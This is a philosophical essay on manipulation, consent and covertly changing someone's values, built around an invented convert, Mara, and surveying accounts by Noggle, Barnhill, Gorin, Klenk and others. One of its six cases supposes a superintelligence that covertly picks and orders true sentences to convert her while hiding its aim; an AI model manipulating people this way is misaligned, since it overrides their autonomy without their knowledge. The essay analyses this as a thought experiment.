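# Persuasion, Consent and the Covert Changing of People's Values

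## The question, and one conversion by six routes

The ethics of influence is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how people may try to change what others believe, want and do. Its usual subjects are consent to medical treatment, advertising, political campaigns and, more recently, software that learns how to steer its users. Philosophers came to it late, and Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) cites a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King as one of the earliest sustained discussions of manipulation. Much of the work since deals with single choices, such as whether a patient agrees to an operation or a diner picks the healthier dish. In a separate literature on free will, philosophers imagine neuroscientists or brainwashers who reprogram all or most of a person's mind.

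A change of values falls somewhere between the two. A person's value system consists of the things they care about for their own sake and the principles they use to rank them. Money usually isn't part of it, because people want money for the sake of something else, but obedience to God or a child's happiness may well be. When people convert, lose their faith or take up a cause, other people nearly always influence them. Suppose two converts end up with exactly the same new values, but someone convinced the first and manipulated the second. Most of us feel that the second has a complaint that the first doesn't. It is surprisingly hard to say what the complaint is, and harder to say whether anyone violated the second convert's rights.

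### Mara

Mara, an invented person, starts with a religious ethic. She thinks God's commands determine what is right, and that a promise made before God binds her even when breaking it would do more good. A year later she is a utilitarian. She thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally, and she would break the promise. She could have come to this view by any of six routes.

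| Route | What happens | What Mara cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Sound argument | A colleague sets out the case for utilitarianism premise by premise and answers her objections. | Nothing relevant |
| (b) Open preaching | A gifted speaker, at a meeting billed as an appeal for the utilitarian cause, moves her with true stories of children whom a small gift would have saved. | Nothing relevant |
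| (c) Selected facts | An acquaintance sends her true reports month after month, picking only those likely to loosen her faith. | The aim, and the part of the method that consists in selection |
| (d) Recruiting friend | A woman befriends her because a utilitarian group wants members. | The aim, and the fact that the friendship is the method |
| (e) Drug | Somebody puts a drug in her drinking water that shifts what she cares about. | The existence of the influence, its method and its aim |
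| (f) Prediction | A superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, works out which true sentences, in which order, will convert her, and then utters them. | The method, and the aim too if the superintelligence keeps it quiet |

Mara ends up with the same values, habits and degree of contentment in all six cases, so anyone who objects to the drug but not to the argument has to find the difference in how she got there. The truth of her new ethic can't be the difference. An argument is sound only if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so calling the colleague's argument sound already grants that utilitarianism is correct, and the drugged Mara has arrived at the same correct view. (A reader who finds this hard to grant can reverse the conversion, from utilitarianism to faith, and the same puzzle arises.) A rule against lying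 doesn't distinguish the cases either, because nobody on any of the six routes needs to tell Mara anything false, and the drug involves no sentences.

Openness can't be the whole answer either, though it looks more promising. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, contrasts two men who want money from a woman called Valerie. Cody threatens to kill her. Rick, a charity worker, gives her what he takes to be good moral reasons to donate. Both let her see what they are doing, but only Rick treats her decently. Todd also describes Jones, who puts on cologne before a date, hoping his date will be attracted to him without reflecting on it. Few people would call that wrong, because someone who agrees to a date knows to expect such tactics. So hiding something from Mara may matter a great deal, but we still need to know what she stands to lose by it and what she can demand of others.

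### Autonomy and claim rights

One thing she might lose is autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), John Christman identifies two components of autonomy, the capacity to rule oneself and the independence of one's deliberation from manipulation by others. He sorts the proposed conditions for self-rule into competence and authenticity. Competence includes rational thought, self-control and the absence of systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns whether the desires and values a person acts on are her own, and a common test is whether she endorses them on reflection. Freedom differs from autonomy because it concerns whether a person can act on her desires, wherever they came from.

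The drugged Mara may pass every test of competence. She reasons well, keeps her temper, and does as she likes without anyone stopping her. If she has lost anything, it is authenticity, and theories differ on what that requires. On some theories, it depends only on how a person's desires fit together now, so all six Maras are equally authentic, because the example gives them the same desires. On others, it depends on how she came to have those desires, which at least allows for a difference between a colleague's argument and a dose in the water.

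Judging a change of values by its history has its own problem, though. Mara's religious ethic came from her parents and her parish, who presumably didn't ask her permission. Christman separates basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal autonomy free of all distorting influence, which perhaps nobody reaches. A complaint against the recruiting friend that relied on the ideal would also condemn most upbringings. Sarah Buss, whose argument Noggle sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denies that manipulation takes away autonomy at all, because the target still makes the choice. The befriended Mara did choose at every step. One reply is that false beliefs or pressure reduce a person's autonomy even if she still chooses. That reply applies to Mara only if the relevant false belief is about the friend, since everything the friend told her about ethics may have been true.

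Even if covert influence does damage autonomy, that alone doesn't show that Mara has a right against it. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, distinguishes a claim right from a mere liberty. You are at liberty to do something if you have no duty to refrain from it, but others may be equally at liberty to get in your way. For example, you are at liberty to pick up a shell on the beach (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rights*, 2005). A claim right places a duty on somebody else, as an employee's right to her wages places a duty on her employer. The employer owes that duty to her in particular, so if he withholds her wages he wrongs her, and she can ordinarily expect an apology and compensation. A rich person who gives nothing to charity, by contrast, may act wrongly without wronging any particular person.

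Mara is plainly at liberty to keep her religious ethic. It is disputed whether she also has a claim that others not change it covertly. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) argues that everyone has a right against mental interference. He thinks the most obvious infringements are physical changes to the brain without consent, which would include the drug's effects. Such a right is much harder to apply to the selected facts.

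A claim right also gives its holder the power to waive it by consenting, which releases someone from the duty. A neighbour who invites you in waives his claim that you stay off his property. Waiving a claim doesn't give it away. An owner who lets a friend use her computer still owns it, and she hasn't given anyone else permission to use it. In the same way, Mara could invite the preacher to try to change her values and still have a complaint against the acquaintance with the reports. Feinberg also describes rights that their holders cannot waive, such as a child's right to schooling, which is also a duty to attend. A right over one's own values could hardly work like that, because Mara would then have a duty to keep the values she has, and she would do wrong by letting even the honest colleague persuade her.

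### Bad outcomes, wrongs and rights

People who object to a covert conversion may mean that it turned out badly, that it was wrong in some respect, that it infringed a right, or that it violated one. Some of these objections can be true of a conversion when others are not.

You can be harmed without being wronged, as when a friend recommends a restaurant in good faith and the oysters make you ill. The honest colleague might do Mara more harm than that if the argument estranges her from her parish and she spends a lonely winter, but nobody would have wronged her.

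A pro tanto wrong is wrong as far as it goes, though other considerations can outweigh it. In Noggle's example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic, such as a guilt trip, to stop her. Irving probably does the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to find an honest way of helping her. Calling his manipulation pro tanto wrong means that this reason to prefer honesty remains even though it is outweighed. A feint in football is not even pro tanto wrong, because misdirection is part of the game and the striker has no such reason to look for a more honest way past the defender.

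A further question is whether Irving infringes any of Tonya's rights. According to Noggle, Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation wrongs people only by infringing some right that they have independently. If she is correct, anyone who thinks that Irving wronged Tonya has to name that right. The same applies to Mara's case, and it is not obvious which right the recruiting friend would have infringed, since the friend took no property, used no force and perhaps told no lies.

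Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* draws a useful distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Suppose that someone has a right that a certain thing not happen. We infringe the right if we bring that thing about. We violate the right if we also act wrongly in doing so, that is, without sufficient justification. Feinberg illustrates infringement with a hiker caught in a blizzard in the mountains. The hiker breaks the window of a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. Surely the hiker may do all this but owes the owner compensation.

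Some philosophers, called specificationists, deny that the hiker infringed any right, because they think the owner's right included an exception for emergencies from the start. Feinberg and Thomson both answer that we think the hiker owes the owner money afterwards, whereas if the owner had no right against the break-in, paying would be a kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two more objections, that nobody could ever list all the exceptions, and that a right can't help settle a dispute if we learn its limits only after settling it. Specificationists have replies, but the idea of a debt that survives a good justification is still useful for Mara's case. Someone could have an excellent reason for converting her covertly and still owe her something, perhaps an apology or at least the truth.

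In Thomson's example, Alfred has a headache and owns an aspirin that he does not want to take. Making him take it would violate his right even if it did more good. Similarly, according to CALI's torts casebook chapter *Trespass to Chattels and Conversion*, even a beneficial invasion of the body can count as battery if the person did not consent to it. So even if the drug leaves Mara happier and more useful to everyone around her, the person who dosed her may still have wronged her.

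Rights also differ in how much it takes to override them, which Thomson calls their stringency. In her best-known example of this, a child will die without a drug, and the only dose within reach is in a locked box whose owner is out of town. We may break open the box, but we may not kill the owner, even if saving the child required it. Thomson then supposes that we reach the owner by telephone and the owner refuses. Breaking open the box now seems suspect in a way it didn't before, at least if the owner greatly values the box and its contents. She points out that we are in the same position if the owner is absent but we know they would refuse. The recruiting friend can't claim that Mara was unreachable, because she sees Mara every week and could ask. If she says nothing because she expects Mara to refuse, her position is much closer to the case where the owner refuses than to the one where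 the owner can't be reached.

### Why values are a special case

Todd discusses a case of Joel Rudinow's in which a man at a fork in the road directs people who ask for Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that ends up there. The travellers now have a false belief, which they will correct when they see the signs for Minsk. They still want to be in Pinsk, so when they find out what happened, they can tell by their own standards that the man harmed them.

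Mara has no such signpost. If we ask her after the drug whether the change was good, she will consult her values, which are now utilitarian. She gives more to people who need it and keeps fewer pointless promises, so she will probably say yes. A year earlier, she would have called the same change a falling away from God. Each answer follows from the standard she holds at the time, so neither is a neutral check on the other. A change of values, unlike the adoption of a false belief, also alters the standard used to judge the change.

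An influencer could instill both a value and the person's approval of it. In one of Todd's cases, neuroscientists use a chip in Jones's brain to give him a desire to rob a store and a desire to have that desire, so he now endorses being the sort of person who robs stores. On an influential account by Harry Frankfurt, acting from desires one wants to have is enough for acting freely. This implies that Jones robs the store freely and responsibly, which seems wrong to many people. Christman describes the general problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he says that a manipulated person's judgements about herself may be as tainted as the desires she is judging. Appealing to a higher-level judgement raises the same doubt about that judgement.

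This also matters for compensation. The cabin owner can come home, count the missing chairs and name a price, because the storm has not changed the owner's view of what chairs are worth. Anyone who wanted to compensate Mara would have to ask the converted Mara what she had lost, and she may answer that she lost nothing. It would be rash to treat that answer as a release from the debt, since the influence may have produced it.

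None of this makes a change of standard wrong in itself. The colleague's argument changes Mara's standard just as much as the drug does. But it makes the method matter more. We can often check a belief that someone gave us by dubious means and forgive the means, but a value that someone gave us is poor evidence of how we came by it. The difference between beliefs and values is also one of degree. A person who comes to distrust every newspaper has changed the standard by which she will judge later reports, and she may be as hard to correct as any convert. Conversions are also seldom total. Mara may still love her sister and hate being made a fool of, though a drug could remove those attachments too. If she ever learns why the woman from the utilitarian group became her friend, she can be angry about it by standards she held both before and after her conversion.

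## What separates argument, open persuasion and covert manipulation

If method is what separates the six Maras, we need a way to sort methods. Argument, which philosophers also call rational persuasion, influences people by offering reasons they can inspect and reject. The colleague uses it. Coercion works by force or by threats that leave no reasonable alternative, and nobody on the six routes uses it. Most philosophers begin by placing manipulation somewhere between the two, but plenty of influence that is neither argument nor coercion seems innocent. The preacher, for example, tells moving stories to people who came to be moved. This is open persuasion, in which the audience can see both the aim and the method, whatever mixture of reasons, feeling and example the persuader uses.

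So manipulation is roughly influence that misuses the target's way of making decisions and is neither argument nor coercion. Philosophers disagree about what counts as misuse, and which of Mara's converters manipulated her depends on the answer.

### What counts as misuse

A popular idea is that manipulators bypass reason. Joseph Raz, whom Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Eric Cave describes one kind of manipulation, motive manipulation, which works by engaging motives the target isn't conscious of. The clearest example of bypassing reason would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine. A message too brief to notice would make you want a drink without your weighing anything up.

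The difficulty is deciding how literally to take "bypass". Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a good deal, so on a literal reading guilt trips aren't manipulation. On a loose reading, any influence that doesn't consist of reasons is manipulation, which would include many everyday acts. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk, dressing well for an interview and patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder. We could exclude the pat on the shoulder by counting fitting emotions as part of reason, but then we would need to know which emotions are fitting.

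*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) proposes that a person has three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones we attend to should be relevant. Desires should fit what we believe we have most reason to do. Emotions should rest on true beliefs and draw our attention to what matters most. On this account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's lever away from its ideal setting. Iago is a clear example, because he fills Othello with false suspicion and then exploits his jealousy. The account also covers people who say nothing false. For example, Jack wants to spend the holidays with his own family, so he reminds his partner Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, expecting her to be too anxious to argue.

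This is often called the trickery account. In Claudia Mills's narrower version, manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* that a seller who bakes cookies before showing a house, so that buyers will like the smell, manipulates them without offering any reasons. But she thinks a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window isn't manipulating anyone.

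Barnhill also thinks that Noggle's account is too broad. An adviser who tells a president that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected may make him more selfish than he ought to be, but the adviser is only appealing to something the president wants. She therefore adds a condition about self-interest, defining manipulation as intentionally and directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the manipulator's ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in the person's self-interest or are unlikely to be in the present context. The word "typically" leaves room for manipulation that helps. Her example is a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine.

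Both Noggle and Barnhill judge manipulation by the influencer's own ideals. This makes sense for lies, since someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith isn't lying. It works less well for conversions, because zealots generally believe they are improving the people they convert.

Cohen also says that manipulation doesn't have to leave the target's mind in a worse state. In one of his cases, Gabby is indifferent between options A and D, and Daphne wants her to choose D. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B. Once Gabby is used to B, moving to C seems sensible, and then so does D. Every step is reasonable, and Gabby had nothing against D to begin with, but Daphne planned the whole sequence without Gabby knowing. Someone could lead a believer out of her church in the same way. I think most people would feel manipulated if they discovered such a plan, although it would be hard to point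 to a single bad belief.

Other manipulators use pressure instead of trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms, so he takes it. They treat such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation by pressure. The account fits nagging and sulking very well, but it doesn't cover someone who lists your options in the order most likely to make you pick his favourite, because he puts no pressure on you. The amount of pressure also doesn't separate manipulation from coercion. Cohen imagines a thug who threatens to beat you up for your shoes, and a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them because he likes toying with people. You may find the million harder to refuse, but only the thug coerces you.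 Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

In *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Noggle describes his 2025 attempt to unite trickery and pressure as ways of getting people to make mistakes. A trick produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure produces an akratic choice, one made against the person's own better judgement. Cohen criticises an earlier version of this idea using a case from Barnhill. You don't want to go camping, and while you are discussing it your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer. You decide, correctly, that going is now better than disappointing them. Your partner has manipulated you, but you haven't made a mistake. This seems to me a good counterexample, though Noggle could reply that your partner manipulated the situation rather than you.

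### Motives and reasons

Moti Gorin's account begins with a case that makes trouble for anyone who thinks argument is always safe. Jacques believes that life has no meaning without God, and that he would have no reason to go on living a meaningless life. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments there are against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James used only argument, and Jacques's reason worked as it should. Gorin concludes that what matters is whether the influencer is guided by the target's reasons. On his definition, A manipulates B if and only if A deliberately and without coercion influences B to do something and one of these conditions holds:

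1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but this isn't what motivates A.
3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately leads B to do it for some other reason.
4. A uses means that don't reliably track reasons.

James falls under condition 2 at best. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses Gorin's example of a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. That politician also falls under condition 2 at best. The pat on the shoulder is again a problem because it seems to fall under condition 4. Cohen also thinks that ulterior motives matter in some conversations and not in others. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her about the useful people she could meet there. He really wants her to go because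 her friend will come if she does. Cohen doesn't consider this manipulation. But he thinks it is manipulation if David, knowing that Dina is attracted to him, approaches her unasked and says the same things. Gorin's definition doesn't take into account who started the conversation.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account drops the emphasis on motives. He says that manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. They exploit her power to reason and choose rather than bypassing it, much as Iago relies on Othello to draw the fatal conclusion himself. Noggle objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that there are many notions of a reason, and we need to know which one Renzo means. This objection is serious when somebody's values are at stake. By the standards of Mara's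 faith, the recruiting friend led her away from what she had reason to do, but if utilitarianism is true, the friend led her towards it, and the only remaining complaint is that she did it for the wrong reason.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method. You manipulate someone if you aim to make her do, think or feel something by some method and disregard whether the method reveals to her whatever reasons there may be for it. You may care a great deal whether she has good reasons, but you are still careless if you would have used the method even if it showed her none of them. In a later chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in Harry Frankfurt's sense, people who don't care whether what they say is true. He adds that Othello could still complain if Desdemona really had been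 unfaithful, because he would have reached a true belief in a bad way. This is the complaint we wanted Mara to have even if her new ethic is correct. But the definition is very broad. It covers parents who coax small children to bed, and it may cover coercion as well. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition.

Perhaps there is no definition to find. Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that "manipulation" is vague in a special way: many features count towards it, but none of them is necessary and none is sufficient. Cohen's book develops the idea. He thinks that we recognise manipulation by its resemblance to clear cases, and that what we see in those cases is one person operating another like a machine. The resemblance grows with several features:

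- an intention to influence the target in this mechanical way
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological weaknesses
- a lack of transparency
- unwanted effects on the target
- a departure from what people expect in the situation

This would explain why every definition has counterexamples. It would also mean, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, that there need not be a single moral reason against all manipulation, since its cases may have nothing in common. In a later work, which Noggle quotes, Barnhill advises finding the particular feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. That seems to me the right advice for applied questions. In Mara's case, the charge usually arises because somebody hid something.

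### Three things to hide

Some philosophers make covertness the distinguishing feature of manipulation. The political theorist Alan Ware did so in 1981, alongside other conditions. As Noggle (2021) summarises his account in *Manipulation in Politics*, A manipulates B when A changes B's tastes, lifestyle, values or choices, or the reasons behind those choices, by restricting or structuring B's alternatives, for instance by withholding information. B must also either not know of, or not understand, the ways in which A affects his choices, and A must be in a position where we would normally hold a moral agent responsible for the results. For Alan Strudler, it is sufficient for manipulation that you change someone's behaviour through a chain of events that has the desired effect only because she is unaware of the chain. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as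 hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of by trying to understand what was affecting her decision.

The standard objection is that a lot of manipulation happens in plain view. In an example Klenk takes from Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. A teenager who nags for a phone doesn't hide anything either. Klenk also imagines Zaire, a marketer and expert on targeted advertising who never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision. If this is manipulation,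 knowing how it works didn't protect her from it.

I find another of Klenk's arguments weaker. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car dealer who plays on a customer's pride manipulates the customer only if the customer doesn't notice. Klenk thinks that whether the dealer has manipulated someone shouldn't depend on the customer, and worries that this view invites us to blame victims for not noticing. But we talk about deception the same way. A liar whom nobody believes has tried to deceive people and failed, and we can blame him for trying.

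Unnoticed influence can also be harmless, and nobody has to be concealing it. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at your operation without your noticing. She affects what happens to you, but she isn't trying to hide, and you wouldn't object if you found out.

It helps to ask what exactly is hidden, because there are three possibilities.

The existence of an influence is hidden when the target doesn't know that anyone is influencing her. This is true of both the drug in Mara's water and the nurse's influence. The nurse's case shows that an influence isn't wrong just because its existence is hidden.

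The method is hidden when a person knows that someone is trying to influence her but not how. People viewing a house know that the owner wants to sell it, but they may not realise why it smells of cookies.

An influencer's aim is hidden when the target doesn't know what the influencer is trying to bring about. Gabby heard all of Daphne's arguments but didn't know where they were leading. Some philosophers think a hidden aim is the mark of manipulation. Radim Belohrad says manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires only that they can plausibly deny their intentions. The nagging teenager is a counterexample to Belohrad's view and probably to Whitfield's too.

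Someone can hide her aim without hiding that she is an influence. The recruiting friend hides her aim and the fact that the friendship is her method, but Mara knows that her friend influences her, as friends do. Finding out would teach Mara that the friendship wasn't what she thought it was, whereas finding out about the drug would teach her that there had been an influence at all. Hidden aims are very common and often innocent, since nobody expects other people to disclose all their intentions. A hidden aim is more serious when the target would treat the influencer differently if she knew it, and the recruiting friend depends on Mara's not knowing.

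### Goodin's questions and the test of disclosure

In 1980 Robert Goodin proposed a test for manipulation: interference is manipulative if it is both deceptive and contrary to the putative will of the people subject to it, that is, to what they would have decided without it. The test works well on lies and rhetorical tricks. Noggle's chapter on politics raises a famous counterexample, the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and the voiceover insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the advertisement as a model of manipulation, but it is difficult to say what was deceptive about its appeal to fear.

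For our purposes, Goodin's second question has a different defect. Mara would have kept her faith if nobody had influenced her, so all six conversions go against her putative will, including the colleague's. The same is true whenever one person changes another's values. That leaves only the question about deception to distinguish the cases, and it is hard to apply to the case of the selected facts, where every report was true.

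A better test is whether the influence would still work, and whether the target would object, if the influencer disclosed everything beforehand. Strudler's condition contains the first half of this test. Argument generally passes. The colleague can tell Mara that he hopes to make her a utilitarian, and his premises will be just as good. The recruiting friend would undermine the recruitment by saying, "I'm spending time with you because my group needs members."

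Neither half is enough alone. The drug would work just as well if somebody told Mara about it while she drank, and Janice's father can announce a guilt trip and still succeed. So we have to ask whether the target would object, and we have to ask her beforehand, since the drugged Mara may be grateful. But people can also object to influence that isn't manipulative. Suppose someone credibly tells the devout Mara that she will lose her faith if she listens to her colleague. She may well refuse to listen, but she would be objecting to losing her faith, not to anything the colleague was hiding, and it would be odd to conclude that he manipulated her by not predicting his own success. I think we should ask whether she would object to the method or the aim once she knew about it, setting aside her dislike of where she would end up. It is often hard to separate that dislike from her other objections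 in practice. Still, this test counts the friend's influence and the drug as manipulation, but not the influence of the colleague or the preacher.

The test also bears on nudges, which is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's word for subtle, non-coercive influences that people deliberately build into a choice to improve it. A cafeteria manager puts salad at eye level. A surgeon says that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, because patients then seem more likely to agree. Defenders say that something has to be at eye level and that the surgeon has to mention one figure first. Noggle answers with the example of Jones, who is on a subway train so crowded that everyone is bound to bump into everyone else, and who uses the crowding to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some framing is inevitable doesn't by itself excuse the surgeon,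 just as the inevitable bumping doesn't excuse Jones.

If the surgeon gave both figures and explained the effect of each, the patient could correct for it. Some nudges still work after people are told about them, and others don't. A nudge that still works isn't necessarily acceptable, since guilt trips also work on people who recognize them. I suspect most diners wouldn't mind learning why the salad was where it was, but patients might mind a good deal if they learned why the surgeon had chosen one figure, since they rely on the surgeon to help them decide.

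### The six routes again

The table applies five of the accounts to Mara. Each cell shows whether the person or machine manipulated her under that account. The colleague and the preacher are assumed to be sincere, and "bypassing reason" is used loosely to mean any influence that doesn't work through reasons.

| Route | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Failing to track reasons | Careless influence | Hidden influence |
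|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sound argument | No | No | No | No | No |
| (b) Open preaching | Yes | No | Probably | Depends | No |
| (c) Selected facts | No | Depends | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| (d) Recruiting friend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (e) Drug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (f) Prediction | Depends | Depends | Probably | Probably | Yes |

The accounts agree that the recruiting friend and the drugger both manipulate Mara. The friend gets Mara to rely on an affection that isn't what it seems, and would have used anything else that worked. The drug makes Mara want things that, at the moment it takes effect, she doesn't believe she has reason to want. Renzo may disagree about the drug, because he thinks manipulators exploit a person's power to choose, and the drug bypasses it. If so, he would need another word for what the drugger did, but nobody would judge the drugger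 less harshly, so we shouldn't give the word "manipulation" too much importance.

The accounts of manipulation disagree about the preacher because they disagree about feeling. On the loose reading of "bypass", moving an audience with stories is already manipulation. Noggle thinks a vivid description of starving children can bring our feelings closer to what the facts deserve, and he calls this non-rational counselling. I find him more convincing, because a person who knows how many children die and feels nothing has probably not grasped what the number means. But telling the stories could still be careless in Klenk's sense if the preacher would have told them just as readily had they shown the audience no reason to give.

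Noggle counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulation, so the case of the selected facts depends on what the acquaintance left out. If he threw away reports that would have supported Mara's faith, he distorted her evidence as much as a liar would have. If he sincerely thought those reports were irrelevant, the trickery account doesn't count his selection as manipulation, even though Mara still didn't know that someone was choosing what she read.

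The superintelligence is the hardest case. Its sentences might be the reasons a patient and brilliant teacher would have given, or they might work because of their order. Cohen describes someone who wants X to be furious with Y. This person tells X about a blunder that X is sure to blame on Y, and mentions only a few sentences later that Z was responsible. Every sentence is true, but by then X is angry, and the truth can't fully calm him. A machine that can predict Mara well enough could do this with her whole value system, and she couldn't tell from the sentences alone whether it had taught her something or manipulated her. On the hidden-influence account, it manipulates her either way, because she can't see the method. That seems too quick to me if the sentences are good reasons and the machine would have withheld them if they weren't.

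### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, though doing so would settle the matter. Allen Wood objects that a word like "manipulation" is more useful if it picks out facts that can then serve as reasons for condemning something. He also gives an example of manipulation that we might applaud, in which a politician skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of calling security.

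Noggle tests the possible views with another version of his story about Tonya and Irving. Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who can get her to reveal where it is only by manipulating her. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving must not do it, even though many people will die. This conclusion is as hard to believe as Kant's notorious view that one must never lie.

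If manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, its wrongness can be outweighed but never cancelled. Irving may then manipulate Tonya to save the city, but he should prefer an honest appeal if one would work equally well. If manipulation is only prima facie wrong, it is presumed wrong unless special circumstances cancel that presumption. If the threat to the city cancels it, Irving has no moral reason to prefer honesty with Tonya.

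Marcia Baron combines the two. She holds that there is always a presumption against manipulation, but that the situation sometimes cancels it, as when an actor plays on our emotions or a footballer sends a defender the wrong way. Where nothing cancels it, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, though a good enough reason can still outweigh that wrong. This seems to me the most plausible account of manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word. It explains why we don't want an apology from the footballer and might think that Irving should at least have looked for another way.

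Cohen rejects even the presumption, saying that manipulation isn't typically bad and that we think otherwise because the most extreme examples are bad. People constantly manipulate each other to smooth over awkwardness and put nervous guests at ease. Cohen (2025) also argues, in *On Manipulation in Politics*, that some political manipulation isn't wrong at all. Part of this dispute is about how widely to use the word "manipulation". Baron could agree that putting a guest at ease isn't wrong but decline to call it manipulation. The recruiting friend's case doesn't depend on this choice, because she manipulated Mara on every account in the table.

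Philosophers who think manipulation is wrong also disagree about why. Harm can't be the whole explanation, since people object to manipulation that benefits them. Mills says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", which suggests that they treat the person as a device. Renzo thinks manipulators do something worse, because they use the person's own agency for their ends. He says this is true even when their end is her happiness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a practical objection, that manipulators substitute their own choices for those of people who usually know their own lives better. This is a good objection to what most advertisers do, but it would be much weaker against a superintelligence that knew Mara better than she knew herself.

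The bomb case also justifies less than it seems to. Irving needs to know where the bomb is, and he could trick Tonya into telling him without changing her values. A drug that made her care about the people in the city would get her to tell him at once, but it would change her far more than necessary.

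## Consent to being influenced

When a patient gives a surgeon permission to open her abdomen, she waives a claim that would otherwise make the operation an assault. Perhaps Mara could waive a similar claim against being influenced. If she had told the woman from the utilitarian group, "You're welcome to try to convert me," she would have much less to complain about. But the honest colleague never asked permission either, and hardly anyone thinks he needed to. So we need to know which kinds of influence require permission, and whether anyone can properly give it for a change in her own values.

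### What makes consent valid

Most of the theory of consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, people consent to someone doing a particular thing under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles to check for cancer hasn't agreed to the same touch for another purpose. His consent is valid if he is competent to give it, has enough information and gives it voluntarily.

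Competence is the ability to understand a choice and make it. Hawkins and Charland (2020), in *Decision-Making Capacity*, note that the law in many Western countries presumes that adults have it. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, call competence a gatekeeping concept because it separates people whose decisions others must accept from people for whom someone else may decide. Mara is competent on all six routes, though she may not remain so once the drug starts working.

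A doctor can keep a patient uninformed by lying or by hiding a bad prognosis in jargon. It is harder to say how much a doctor must volunteer, and there are three legal standards for this: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given her own idea of a good life, however odd. For a change of values, only the last seems strict enough. Most people wouldn't care much whether a new acquaintance was a utilitarian, but Mara would, because she thinks losing her faith would mean falling away from God.

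Coercion makes consent involuntary, but a lack of good alternatives doesn't always. A patient who must choose between death and a drug with nasty side effects can still consent to the drug. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer suggest that consent is invalid in such cases only if the offer unfairly reduces the person's options. On that view, a lonely woman can validly agree to let a group try to convert her in return for its company, unless the group first drove her other friends away.

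Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation invalidates consent, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they disagree about which influences are manipulative. In a minor case, a doctor might put the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis to make the whole sound more hopeful, and it is unclear whether this makes the patient's consent any less valid. People can agree to be fooled, as a magician's audience does, but their agreement is invalid if someone tricked them into it. If the recruiting friend asked Mara's permission after six months, Mara might say yes to please a woman whose affection was part of the recruitment, and that consent would count for very little.

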